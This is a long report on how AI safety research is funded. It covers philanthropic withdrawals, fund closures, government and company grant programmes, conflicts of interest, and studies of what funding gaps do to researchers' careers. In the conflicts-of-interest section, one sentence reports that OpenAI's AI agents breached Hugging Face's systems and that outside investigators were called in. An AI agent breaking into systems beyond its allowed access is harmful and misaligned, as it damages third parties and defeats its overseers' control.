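The 2024 withdrawal also ended Good Ventures' support for LessWrong. Late that year Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $4.45 million and earn $2.55 million over the following year. That left a gap of about $158,000 a month, so its cash would last less than six weeks. It also had a $1 million mortgage payment due in March. Habryka believed that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He has an interest in saying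 so, but his claim is consistent with Good Ventures' statement that quality was not the reason for the withdrawal.

Lightcone survived by appealing to its readers. Donations, mostly from private individuals, covered its net spending of about $3.1 million in 2025. At the end of that year it had to appeal again, for $2 million to get through 2026, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million. Few of the other groups that Good Ventures dropped could ask for donations on a website with millions of visitors or rent out a conference venue.

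Moskovitz did not cut all ties. He helps fund Lightcone Commons, which Habryka set up. It adds a fee of up to 3% to each grant to cover its own costs.

### Who filled the gaps

Todd estimated that the groups Good Ventures did not fund could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He had just served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he judged that these groups had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as others to win a grant.

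The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round, but allocated more than $19 million in response to such openings. Todd thought good projects were still short of money, including Non-Trivial, which needed another $1 million. He also described funding gaps unrelated to the withdrawal. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States were wary of appearing to be under American influence, and Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits because it had struggled to hire people to assess them.

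Replacement funding covered only part of the losses at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to *Has your organisation lost funding*. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, agreed to sustain the insect research through 2026, but the rest had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had probably also lost money for research on digital sentience, for which it had found some replacement funding but no long-term commitments.

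Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and gave the Navigation Fund as an example. The fund had once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole round. That money seems never to have materialised, according to Manifund, and the Navigation Fund has removed the figure from its website.

In October 2025, nine months after Todd's article, Coefficient said it could usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If so, the gaps had not closed. But Todd and Coefficient were both trying to attract donors, and their multiples are their own estimates.

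### Too few grantmakers

A funder can neglect an area by failing to hire for it. Peter Favaloro, who was building a new team for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants for a year or two. But Favaloro added that when the staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

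These two observations conflict less than they seem to, because grantmakers also help create projects. A former Coefficient grantmaker described drafting ideas for organisations, recruiting founders and persuading applicants to be more ambitious. When there are too few grantmakers to do this, fewer projects develop far enough to be funded.

The same grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating AI safety grants. If the main grantmakers give the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, that is $31–62 million per staff member. Coefficient had no time to assess some proposals that might well have met its standard, so it turned them down or left them waiting. It also paused its open call for AI governance, partly so that staff could look for projects themselves. A rejected applicant may not know whether the idea was weak or the staff were busy, and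 so may abandon a good project.

Small teams also suffer more when someone leaves. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November 1, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced recipients for two research calls whose decisions were due that summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, and applicants may have heard back privately.

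### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF funded people these large funders seldom reached. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* described it as the most obvious, and sometimes the only, place to seek funding for much technical safety research. Between 2017 and 2026 the LTFF made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its public database shows that it then declined sharply.

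| Period | Grants recorded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year through 2024 | 100–200 | $5–6 million |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | 13 | $0.69 million |

Late record-keeping explains some of the fall. In October 2026, for example, the fund's administrators added seven grants from early that year. But they would have to find 80 missing grants for 2025 to bring that year's count up to the low end of the earlier range.

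The managers were still interested in the subject and had money to spend. In February 2025 they switched to fixed application rounds, and one of them wrote in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) that there had never been a better time to work on AI safety. When they closed the fund in August 2026, it held about $3.7 million, enough for three years of grants at the 2025 rate.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers in a personal capacity, gives several other reasons. The managers made grants part-time and had found work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Other grantmakers had also started making many small grants, which few did when the LTFF began.

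The fund also had difficulties because it was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the grants that most excited the managers, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to policy, created legal or reputational risks for that charity and took up a disproportionate amount of time. The author had begun to avoid considering some of these grants, and called the charity's caution reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

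The author also doubted that the field most needed more hours of evaluation. In the author's view, full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or building organisations to recognise important ideas that others have overlooked. This differs from the diagnosis at Coefficient, though a field could lack both staff time and good judgement. Staff time matters more to an applicant waiting for a decision on a $40,000 salary.

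Most of the waiting applications went to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent. *Lightcone Commons* planned a funding round every three months at its launch, and the platform now aims for one every month. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from individuals at any time and usually grants less than $150,000, but it has one full-time grantmaker and had published no grants by November 1.

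BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, more than the LTFF made in nine years. But its average grant is only about $7,000, which means many of them pay for a short project or a trip rather than a year's work. BlueDot and Lightcone Commons also both draw on Moskovitz's fortune.

Small donors also lost a recommendation when the Transformative AI Fund replaced the LTFF. Its managers chose a new name because they thought the LTFF's record belonged to the people who had run it. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, takes the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and did not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the successor. It also had to remove its recommendation of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was closing too.

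### Late decisions and a withdrawn grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on April 22. It had said it would announce recommendations in September, and it did so on September 30, more than five months after the deadline. Three weeks before the announcement, Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators.

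Applicants also had little idea how much money was available. The organisers had estimated $14–28 million for the round and ended up recommending $63 million. The "Freedom" track, one of three, grew from an estimated $2–4 million to $31 million. The increase benefited those who won grants, but nobody could have planned a budget around the estimates.

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the round's evaluators called the process slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator thought the grants themselves were moderately good, and probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money. The fund also lets about 40 people approve smaller grants more quickly between rounds, from a combined budget of about $20 million.

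As described earlier, the fund withdrew its recommendation for a researcher in October over his public statements. The organisers have since given two tests for such cases. They do not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Recipients can easily comply with the first test, but the second is vaguer, and a harsh critic of an AI company might reasonably wonder whether it applies to their work.

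The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship without any such dispute, closing a route into research. The fellowship took no applications in autumn 2026, and the institute's only open programme pays people who make videos and other media about AI safety.

### Research agendas and criticism

A researcher who needs money has a reason to propose what the largest funder likes, even if nobody asks for it. Critics argue that this narrows the field. A funder can narrow it most directly by withdrawing, as in 2024, when work on digital minds lost its main potential donor for over a year. Todd gives the example of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason. Open Philanthropy judged most of this research to be below its standard, but Todd thought some of the work it rejected might still deserve funding.

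Habryka criticized the funding system itself. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff, and people close to them, had for years discouraged him, mostly in conversation, from building tools to bring in other donors. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. He also accepted, based on Habryka's account of how people felt, that his decisions had produced a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended.

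In 2025, another critic, who had built up an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, examined the staff of five large AI safety funders. Almost none of the staff had made grants outside effective altruism, and academic-style thinkers outnumbered political advocates four to one. The critic counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and thought the grantmakers' backgrounds partly explained this ratio. The funders also lacked written scoring criteria for most governance grants. All five funders saw a draft and several sent corrections, but the critic said none of them changed the main argument.

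The critic wanted more money for advocacy, and a grantmaker's career history is weak evidence of poor choices. Research may be easier to do well than advocacy, or easier for a foundation to support legally. The lack of written criteria is a more serious criticism, because applicants who don't know how a funder will judge them have to guess from its past grants, which favours proposals that resemble earlier ones.

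It is harder to tell whether a dominant funder silences criticism. Habryka told Moskovitz in public that Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole were probably bad for the world, and the two kept talking. But Habryka had already lost most of that funding. People with pending applications have more at stake, and if any keep quiet, nobody can count them. Moskovitz said he would explain less because each explanation he gave provided more material for attacks, which leaves applicants to guess more about his reasons.

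Coefficient conceded much of the argument in its reply. In October 2025 it admitted that it had been slow to act on its own view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was now catching up. It was glad that AISTOF had been supporting this research independently, and cited this when it asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

AISTOF shows that a small fund can keep a neglected line of research alive, but it is far too small to replace Coefficient. Tallinn's money has widened the range of work more clearly, since his priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. New donors widen it less if they follow Coefficient's recommendations, because they add money without an independent judgment of what to fund. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety.

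The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks nine outside organisations for their opinion of disputed grants. It has named four of them, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which have both received its money. The organisations' advice isn't binding, but it gives established recipients some influence over whether newcomers or rivals get funded.

### Political pressure on donors

Moskovitz listed anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work" among the burdens that money could not offset. He also gave an example from San Francisco. In 2019, he and Tuna made a grant for unrelated work to a group that years later backed Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Many people there disliked them because they mistakenly believed the two had supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for him, and a public correction helped only a little.

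The episode affected how he thought about giving money through others. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that he could truthfully say the choices were not his. His staff replied that the public would hold him responsible anyway, and he came to agree. A donor who expects to be blamed for every later use of a grant has a reason to avoid both controversial groups and intermediaries that might fund them.

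The attacks have since become national. Sacks has criticised the field's wealthy donors, and Bass has criticised the couple over shares they allegedly hold in Anthropic. Coefficient gives away new stakes in AI companies, which is meant to keep its AI policy funding free of any financial interest in those companies. This may weaken Bass's criticism, but it does not address the broader complaint that a few rich people are paying for a political movement.

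So far the attacks have not driven Moskovitz out of the field, and his giving to it has continued to grow. Political pressure seems more likely to change which groups a donor supports than to end the support. Think tanks and campaigners are the most exposed to it, while critics have less to object to in a laboratory that studies the inner workings of language models.

The exposed groups are also the hardest for other donors to rescue. Coefficient argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than elsewhere, because a group's donors affect how others see it. A conservative think tank benefits from having recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. If a donor drops such a group under political pressure, another donor with the same amount of money may not be able to take its place.

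## Money from governments and AI companies

Governments and AI companies have far more money than the private donors behind most independent AI safety research, so in principle either could replace a donor who goes bankrupt or loses interest. So far they have offered outside researchers only limited help, because they spend most of their AI safety money on their own staff and computing. Their outside grants are small compared with Coefficient's, and several programmes have ended or changed direction within a few years.

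### British grants

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. In October 2026 the government allocated it £120 million (about $160 million) for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The article gives no period for that sum, but over three years it would come to about $53 million a year, a little less than Longview gave to AI safety in 2025. Most of the money will probably pay for the institute's own work.

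The UK AI Security Institute also makes grants. Its Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits, in Britain and abroad, £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. The larger Alignment Project pays up to £1 million per project and can also provide cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

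The Alignment Project opened on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million, and gave applicants six weeks to apply. The institute announced the awards in February 2026, just over five months after the deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took about as long in its 2026 main round. By the time of the announcement, other backers had raised the total to over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 per project.

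The whole fund is worth about $36 million, and Coefficient committed nearly ten times as much to AI safety and security in 2025. Only part of the fund is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about 21%, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and several other backers are companies or philanthropic funders.

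The same announcement promised a second round for summer 2026. In March the project's website still said that applications were expected to reopen then, but by August it said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute gave no reason, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

This delay was worse for applicants because the programme pooled support from several funders. Public bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also back the Alignment Project. When the institute decided not to repeat the programme that year, applicants lost a way to reach all of these funders with one application.

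The institute may not want to become a larger funder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it should concentrate on what only it can do and avoid overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. That may be good advice for the institute, but following it would close one of the few public sources of grants for alignment research.

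Britain's second public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs ambitious, high-risk research. In 2024 it announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory and formal verification. The programme has little to offer a researcher who tests chatbots for deception. ARIA also joined the 2026 call for research on how AI agents interact, which offered up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project.

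Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years when it launched the institute in 2024. That is about US$7 million a year, less than the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. But a five-year commitment is unusually long for the field, and gives researchers more time to train students and plan experiments.

### American cuts and the new programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States. Its first programme devoted to AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million scheme to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards in October 2023.

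In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants, starting with work on diversity and misinformation. Within a few months it had cancelled well over a thousand. The number of AI safety projects among them is uncertain and depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Broad definitions include research on algorithmic fairness and AI-generated disinformation, which was close to the subjects NSF had singled out. Research on alignment and interpretability was not close to those subjects, so its direct losses were probably much smaller.

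An alignment researcher could still lose a grant for reasons unrelated to alignment. In late July 2025, NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute between the Trump administration and the university. In August, a judge ordered NSF to restore them. The administration also proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but university departments had to plan for months without knowing the outcome.

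The US AI Safety Institute, founded in late 2023 as a counterpart to the British institute, had a different kind of shock. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired staff, though it eventually dismissed far fewer. In March, Wired reported that new agreements with the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" and instead included a request to help reduce "ideological bias" in models.

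In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new instructions emphasised national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. CAISI kept testing models, but outside researchers who had joined when the institute's stated purpose was safety had to work under new terms or leave. A new administration can change the priorities of several agencies at once, whereas private donors usually change theirs at different times, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

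The American government has since started funding research on much the same subjects under another name. AI Forge is a joint programme of NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and CAISI helps to run it. It funds university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (producing evidence that a system is safe to use). According to Manifund, the programme's second round is open to American universities and offers about $1.5 million per project for one year, and first submissions closed on November 6, 2026.

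These awards are large for academic research, and each is worth more than the Alignment Project's maximum. But they are short, and a doctorate in computer science often takes five years or more, so a professor who admits a student on a one-year award has to find money for the remaining years. Independent nonprofits cannot lead a project. Even if AI Forge made 20 awards in the round, they would total $30 million, or 3% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

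The White House also interrupted the British institute's work in September 2026, without affecting its budget, by asking the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, the institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on the companies' goodwill. It regained access after 17 days. During a longer interruption, its staff would still have been paid but could not have done one of their main jobs, testing models before their public release.

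### Safety teams inside companies

AI companies, through their own safety teams, are the largest source of funding for AI safety research that doesn't depend on philanthropy. Researchers on these teams have steady salaries, ample computing power and access to unreleased models, and don't have to apply for grants. But company leaders can reassign a team or stop its work at any time.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. OpenAI announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

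When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise resembled a grantmaker's commitment, but the recipients worked for the company that made it and had even less power to enforce it.

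The dissolution of the Superalignment team mainly harmed its research programme. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Experienced researchers at a leading company can usually find another job quickly, unlike Korbinian Kettnaker, the doctoral student who left Cambridge after FTX failed. The dissolution also affected people outside OpenAI. The $9.9 million in OpenAI research grants counted for 2024 appears to have come from a scheme that the team had set up, and grantees who hoped for a renewal could no longer ask that team.

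Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company funds safety and interpretability research from its own budget, not from its new charitable fund, because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. That commercial value gives the research some protection in a bad year, because cutting it would make the products worse. Research with less commercial value, such as work that could show a model should not be released, has less protection.

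The fund, worth about $78 billion at the December 4 share price, could pay for independent safety research many times over. Anthropic has mentioned large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possibilities, and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a nonprofit that took money from it would be taking money from Anthropic. The company set up the fund as a company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving.

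### Grants and gifts from companies

Companies also support outside researchers with grants or free use of their products. The table lists the main recent offers as of November 2026.

| Source | Announced value | What recipients get | Terms and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Grants | Most of it spent; apparently winding down |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | Over $130 million | Grants | No list of grants and no way to apply |
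| Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing power | British research on the safety and security of AI agents |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Credits, access to models and technical support | For one British biosecurity laboratory |
| Mercor | $5 million | Research costs and experts' time | Institutions in the US or Britain |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits for its own product | Safety research on open-weight models |

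The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up its fund in October 2023. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing and the Forum took over. The Forum made most of the grants in 2024 and 2025. It named its latest recipients in December 2025 and, according to Manifund, has added none in 2026. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects". Its members could easily have afforded to refill the fund, so they chose to let it decline.

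The OpenAI Foundation has promised much more, announcing seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026. Its goal is to invest $1 billion within a year, measured by signed agreements rather than cash paid out. The sum for AI safety research is unclear, because its $130 million in AI resilience grants also covers biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people. If a quarter of that went to model safety, it would be about $33 million, far below the $250 million Manifund expects the foundation to give to AI safety this year.

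The foundation has also been slow to hire. It has publicly named three people working on AI resilience, including the programme's head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In November it was still looking for a programme officer for the safety of AI models. By then, an advertisement for a director of work on formal methods, the mathematical checking of software, had disappeared from its website; the foundation may have filled the post or dropped it. Without an application process or a list of recipients, researchers can't tell whether the foundation is likely to fund their kind of work.

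Gifts of computing are worth less to most nonprofits than their announced value. Suppose a research group spends $2 million a year on staff and $500,000 on computing. Free computing can save it at most $500,000 a year. The group might use any additional computing to run larger experiments, which could be valuable, but it still has to raise the $2 million for salaries from someone else. The gift may also cost the donor less than the announced value, because a company can value credits at the price it charges customers.

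In-kind contributions can make up much of the total in a funding announcement. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced backing of "up to £300mn" for the British biosecurity laboratory, of which £100 million is government money. The rest is up to £200 million in credits, access and services from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such gifts also favor certain subjects or methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, its service for adapting AI models, and suggests topics concerning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released models of this kind. The suggested topics include how badly an open-weight model could be misused, and the company invites other ideas. But a researcher who doubts that companies should release such models might reasonably hesitate to apply. Mercor,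 which supplies human experts to AI companies, does not fund startups that sell AI training data, a rule that excludes some of its possible competitors.

### Conflicts of interest

Much of the money available to researchers who examine AI companies comes from those companies or from people who own shares in them. Even if funders don't demand favourable results, researchers may avoid subjects that could jeopardise their next grant, and readers who know about the funding may discount a correct finding that favours the companies.

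In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would stop threatening to. The agreements applied to employees, not outside researchers, but they show how much pressure an AI company can put on potential critics who hold its shares.

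Outside funding can give an investigator more independence. Stan reported in September 2026 that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's funding came mainly from Coefficient, so it could displease OpenAI without losing most of its income. Funding such an organisation in advance is useful because a company needs investigators quickly after an incident, before anyone has time to raise money.

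Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. If he and Tuna still own those shares, they could gain from a Redwood report that damaged OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's work. Even so, OpenAI's defenders could point to the shares to dismiss a critical report, just as critics could dismiss a mild report if OpenAI had funded Redwood.

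The next group of donors will make this harder to avoid. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. Coefficient would then advise owners of Anthropic shares while funding groups that evaluate Anthropic's models. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in creating safeguards for AI because it can move faster than government, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". His argument is strongest if the donors' wealth doesn't depend on the companies the safeguards would restrain.

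Public money doesn't remove the problem either. OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project, although it said its money would not affect which projects the British institute chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, Redwood's chief executive and several academics. These people are among the best judges of alignment research, and excluding everyone with company ties would make the board much weaker. The government's larger conflict of interest is that it needs the companies' models for testing and wants their help with projects such as the biosecurity laboratory.

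### Refusing company money or giving shares away

The Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. This suits the work it funds, which includes international cooperation in Asia and AI governance in Europe. It is also considering projects on the oversight of AI companies. A regulator may take a grantee's advice more seriously if no AI company has paid for it.

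The rule excludes the donors whose giving is likely to grow fastest. TechCrunch valued the pledges of Anthropic's staff and the company's matching shares at about $76 billion. Astralis had raised about $60 million in 2026 by August. A fund with the same rule therefore can't expect to raise as much as other grantmakers may.

The rule also depends on who employs the donor, not on what the donor owns. An outside investor with a large stake in Anthropic might be allowed to give, while a junior employee with a few shares would not. It is unclear from the description Manifund quotes whether the rule covers former employees who have kept their shares. Astralis's grantees may also accept money from other funders that have no such rule.

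Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies whose work it considers useful for safety. Under its October 2026 policy, it will by default give these shares away, to avoid a financial interest in companies that its grants might affect. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) names the recipient as the foundation's British charity, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient estimates that it will have invested several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though the value of the shares is uncertain.

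A malaria charity is a sensible choice, since it has no part in AI policy and little reason to influence it. But Coefficient already gives the charity a lot of money, including a $212 million grant announced in August 2026 (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, then promised $2 billion more for malaria work over two years, some of which may go to the charity.

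This leaves an indirect financial interest. Suppose the donated shares rise in value by $100 million. The charity could buy more nets, but Coefficient could also give it $100 million less in cash and spend that money on something else. Coefficient would then gain as much as if it had kept the shares.

That is unlikely to matter much for the next few years. The shares will not produce cash for some time, and the charity says it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, so a windfall would not soon meet its needs. Coefficient has also committed most of its malaria money in advance. The interest would become stronger if the shares grew very valuable while Coefficient was deciding its later malaria grants.

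The policy does not cover the couple's older investments. One critic has claimed, without confirmation, that Good Ventures holds billions of dollars in Anthropic stock. If so, giving away new shares in much smaller companies would remove only a small part of the conflict of interest. The policy also means that if one of these companies succeeds, AI safety research gets none of the profit, which it could have kept as a reserve.

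Both policies address money but not dependence on AI companies for access to models. METR refuses these companies' money but still uses their models for free. It could pay for ordinary use from its grants, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model from a company that doesn't want to provide it.

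## What a gap in funding does to researchers

The histories of FTX's grantees lack a comparison group, so they can't show how often losing a grant ends a research career. Economists have made that comparison in other sciences, mainly American biomedicine, where they can match university payrolls to tax records. The effects they estimate range from small to severe, partly because their studies covered different kinds of funding loss and different groups of people.

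### Late renewals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of American biomedical research. Its standard grant, the R01, supports one project for up to five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. Sometimes the NIH approves a renewal, but the money arrives after the old grant has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the people on the payroll during these gaps.

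The study linked university records of who worked on each grant with earnings and tax data to see where those people worked later. It compared laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with those whose renewals came on time. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same period, so differences between the groups that stay constant over time don't distort the result.

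In laboratories with a single R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the probability that a person would not be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. Roughly half of the additional people without American jobs seem to have left the country permanently, judging by the 2020 census, and their chance of publishing in a given year fell by 90%.

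People who kept working in the United States after a funding interruption earned 20% less than their continuously funded peers, with the largest falls among graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff below the rank of professor. Professors usually have a university salary to fall back on, while a postdoc's pay often comes entirely from a grant.

The effects were much weaker in laboratories with more than one R01, probably because the head could move people onto another grant until the renewal arrived. Having grants that ended at different times protected these laboratories, even though the grants all came from the NIH. A nonprofit with two overlapping grants from Coefficient would have similar protection against a late decision, but none if Coefficient left the field.

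A late renewal may also reflect a laboratory already in decline. If reviewers asked for a second application because the first was weak, some of the staff might have left anyway. Difference-in-differences can't fully remove the effect of a decline that began shortly before the gap. On the other hand, Tham and colleagues studied only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, and losing a grant for good probably does more damage.

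### Cuts to a whole field

When one laboratory's grant renewal is late, its staff can look for work in similar laboratories nearby, but that is harder when the whole field loses money. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) identified 61 narrow fields in which American federal funding had dropped by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. It compared researchers who had relied on those fields' money with researchers in 210 fields that had never had such a large cut. The data covered about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, including 1,300 in the fields that lost money.

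The table gives their main estimates. The averages are for all the researchers in the sample, in a typical year.

| Outcome for a researcher | Average | Change after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Spending from federal grants | – | down 28% |
| Total research funding | – | down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | – | up 29% |
| Biomedical publications | 0.30 | down 15% |
| Chance of working at a university | 50% | down by about 30% of the average |
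| Chance of joining a brand-new technology company | 0.23% | down by about 80% of the average |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | roughly doubled |

The fields' funding returned to its earlier level in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower. Some had presumably lost the students and results they needed to win the next grant. University employment fell by the equivalent of about 15 people in every hundred, five times the effect that Tham and colleagues found for leaving American employment altogether. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a researcher who moves from a university to a company counts only in the first.

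Researchers who had recently won a grant when the cut came were largely unaffected. The losses fell on those whose grants were closer to ending and who needed new money while funding was scarce. When a grant ends can therefore matter as much to a researcher as the size of the cut.

The cuts also changed what researchers produced. The publications lost tended to be basic research and more highly cited work, while the additional patents tended to be lower quality. Babina and colleagues attribute much of this to the move from federal to private money, because companies often ask for rights to the results. More than 40% of the privately owned patents went to the company that had funded the research.

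The publication estimate is the weakest of these. It covers only biomedical journals, and the yearly figures are noisy enough that the economists urge caution in interpreting the average. They also studied only cuts that were later reversed, to exclude fields that were losing money because they had run out of ideas. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the estimate doesn't cover permanent cuts.

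### Narrowly rejected applicants

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) report a much more reassuring result in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*. They studied every R01 application to the NIH from 1980 to 2000, funded or not. Because the NIH scores applications and funds the best until the money runs out, applicants just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the grant itself.

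Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that an applicant who missed out would still have published about 14 papers. They suggest that rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, their estimate measures the advantage of an NIH grant over the applicant's next-best source of money, and is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who had no other source.

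This result can be reconciled with the losses among laboratory staff because Jacob and Lefgren counted the papers of the scientists who applied. Suppose a professor loses a grant, lets a postdoc go, and wins another grant eight months later. The professor may publish as much as before, partly from results the postdoc left behind, while the postdoc has left research. A study of professors would find almost no harm, even though the harm to postdocs was great.

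The rejected applicants had each missed out on one grant, and they could still seek others because the NIH and other funders went on supporting thousands of projects. After a cut to a whole field, everyone who needs money applies to the same remaining funders, as the FTX grantees did in November 2022. The severe estimates are a better guide to the effects of such a cut, and the mild one to those of an ordinary rejection.

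### The American terminations of 2025

In early 2025 the NIH ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It froze another 1,534 grants between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). Early-career researchers and women lost a disproportionate share. The study by Oliveira, Huang and colleagues is the fullest record of who lost money, but it does not estimate the effect on careers, which will take years of employment data to measure.

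Some of the cancelled grants were fellowships for individual doctoral students. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) points out that many of these awards went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements, which left students uncertain for months. A reinstated award looks like a full recovery in a grant database, but its holder may already have had to take another job.

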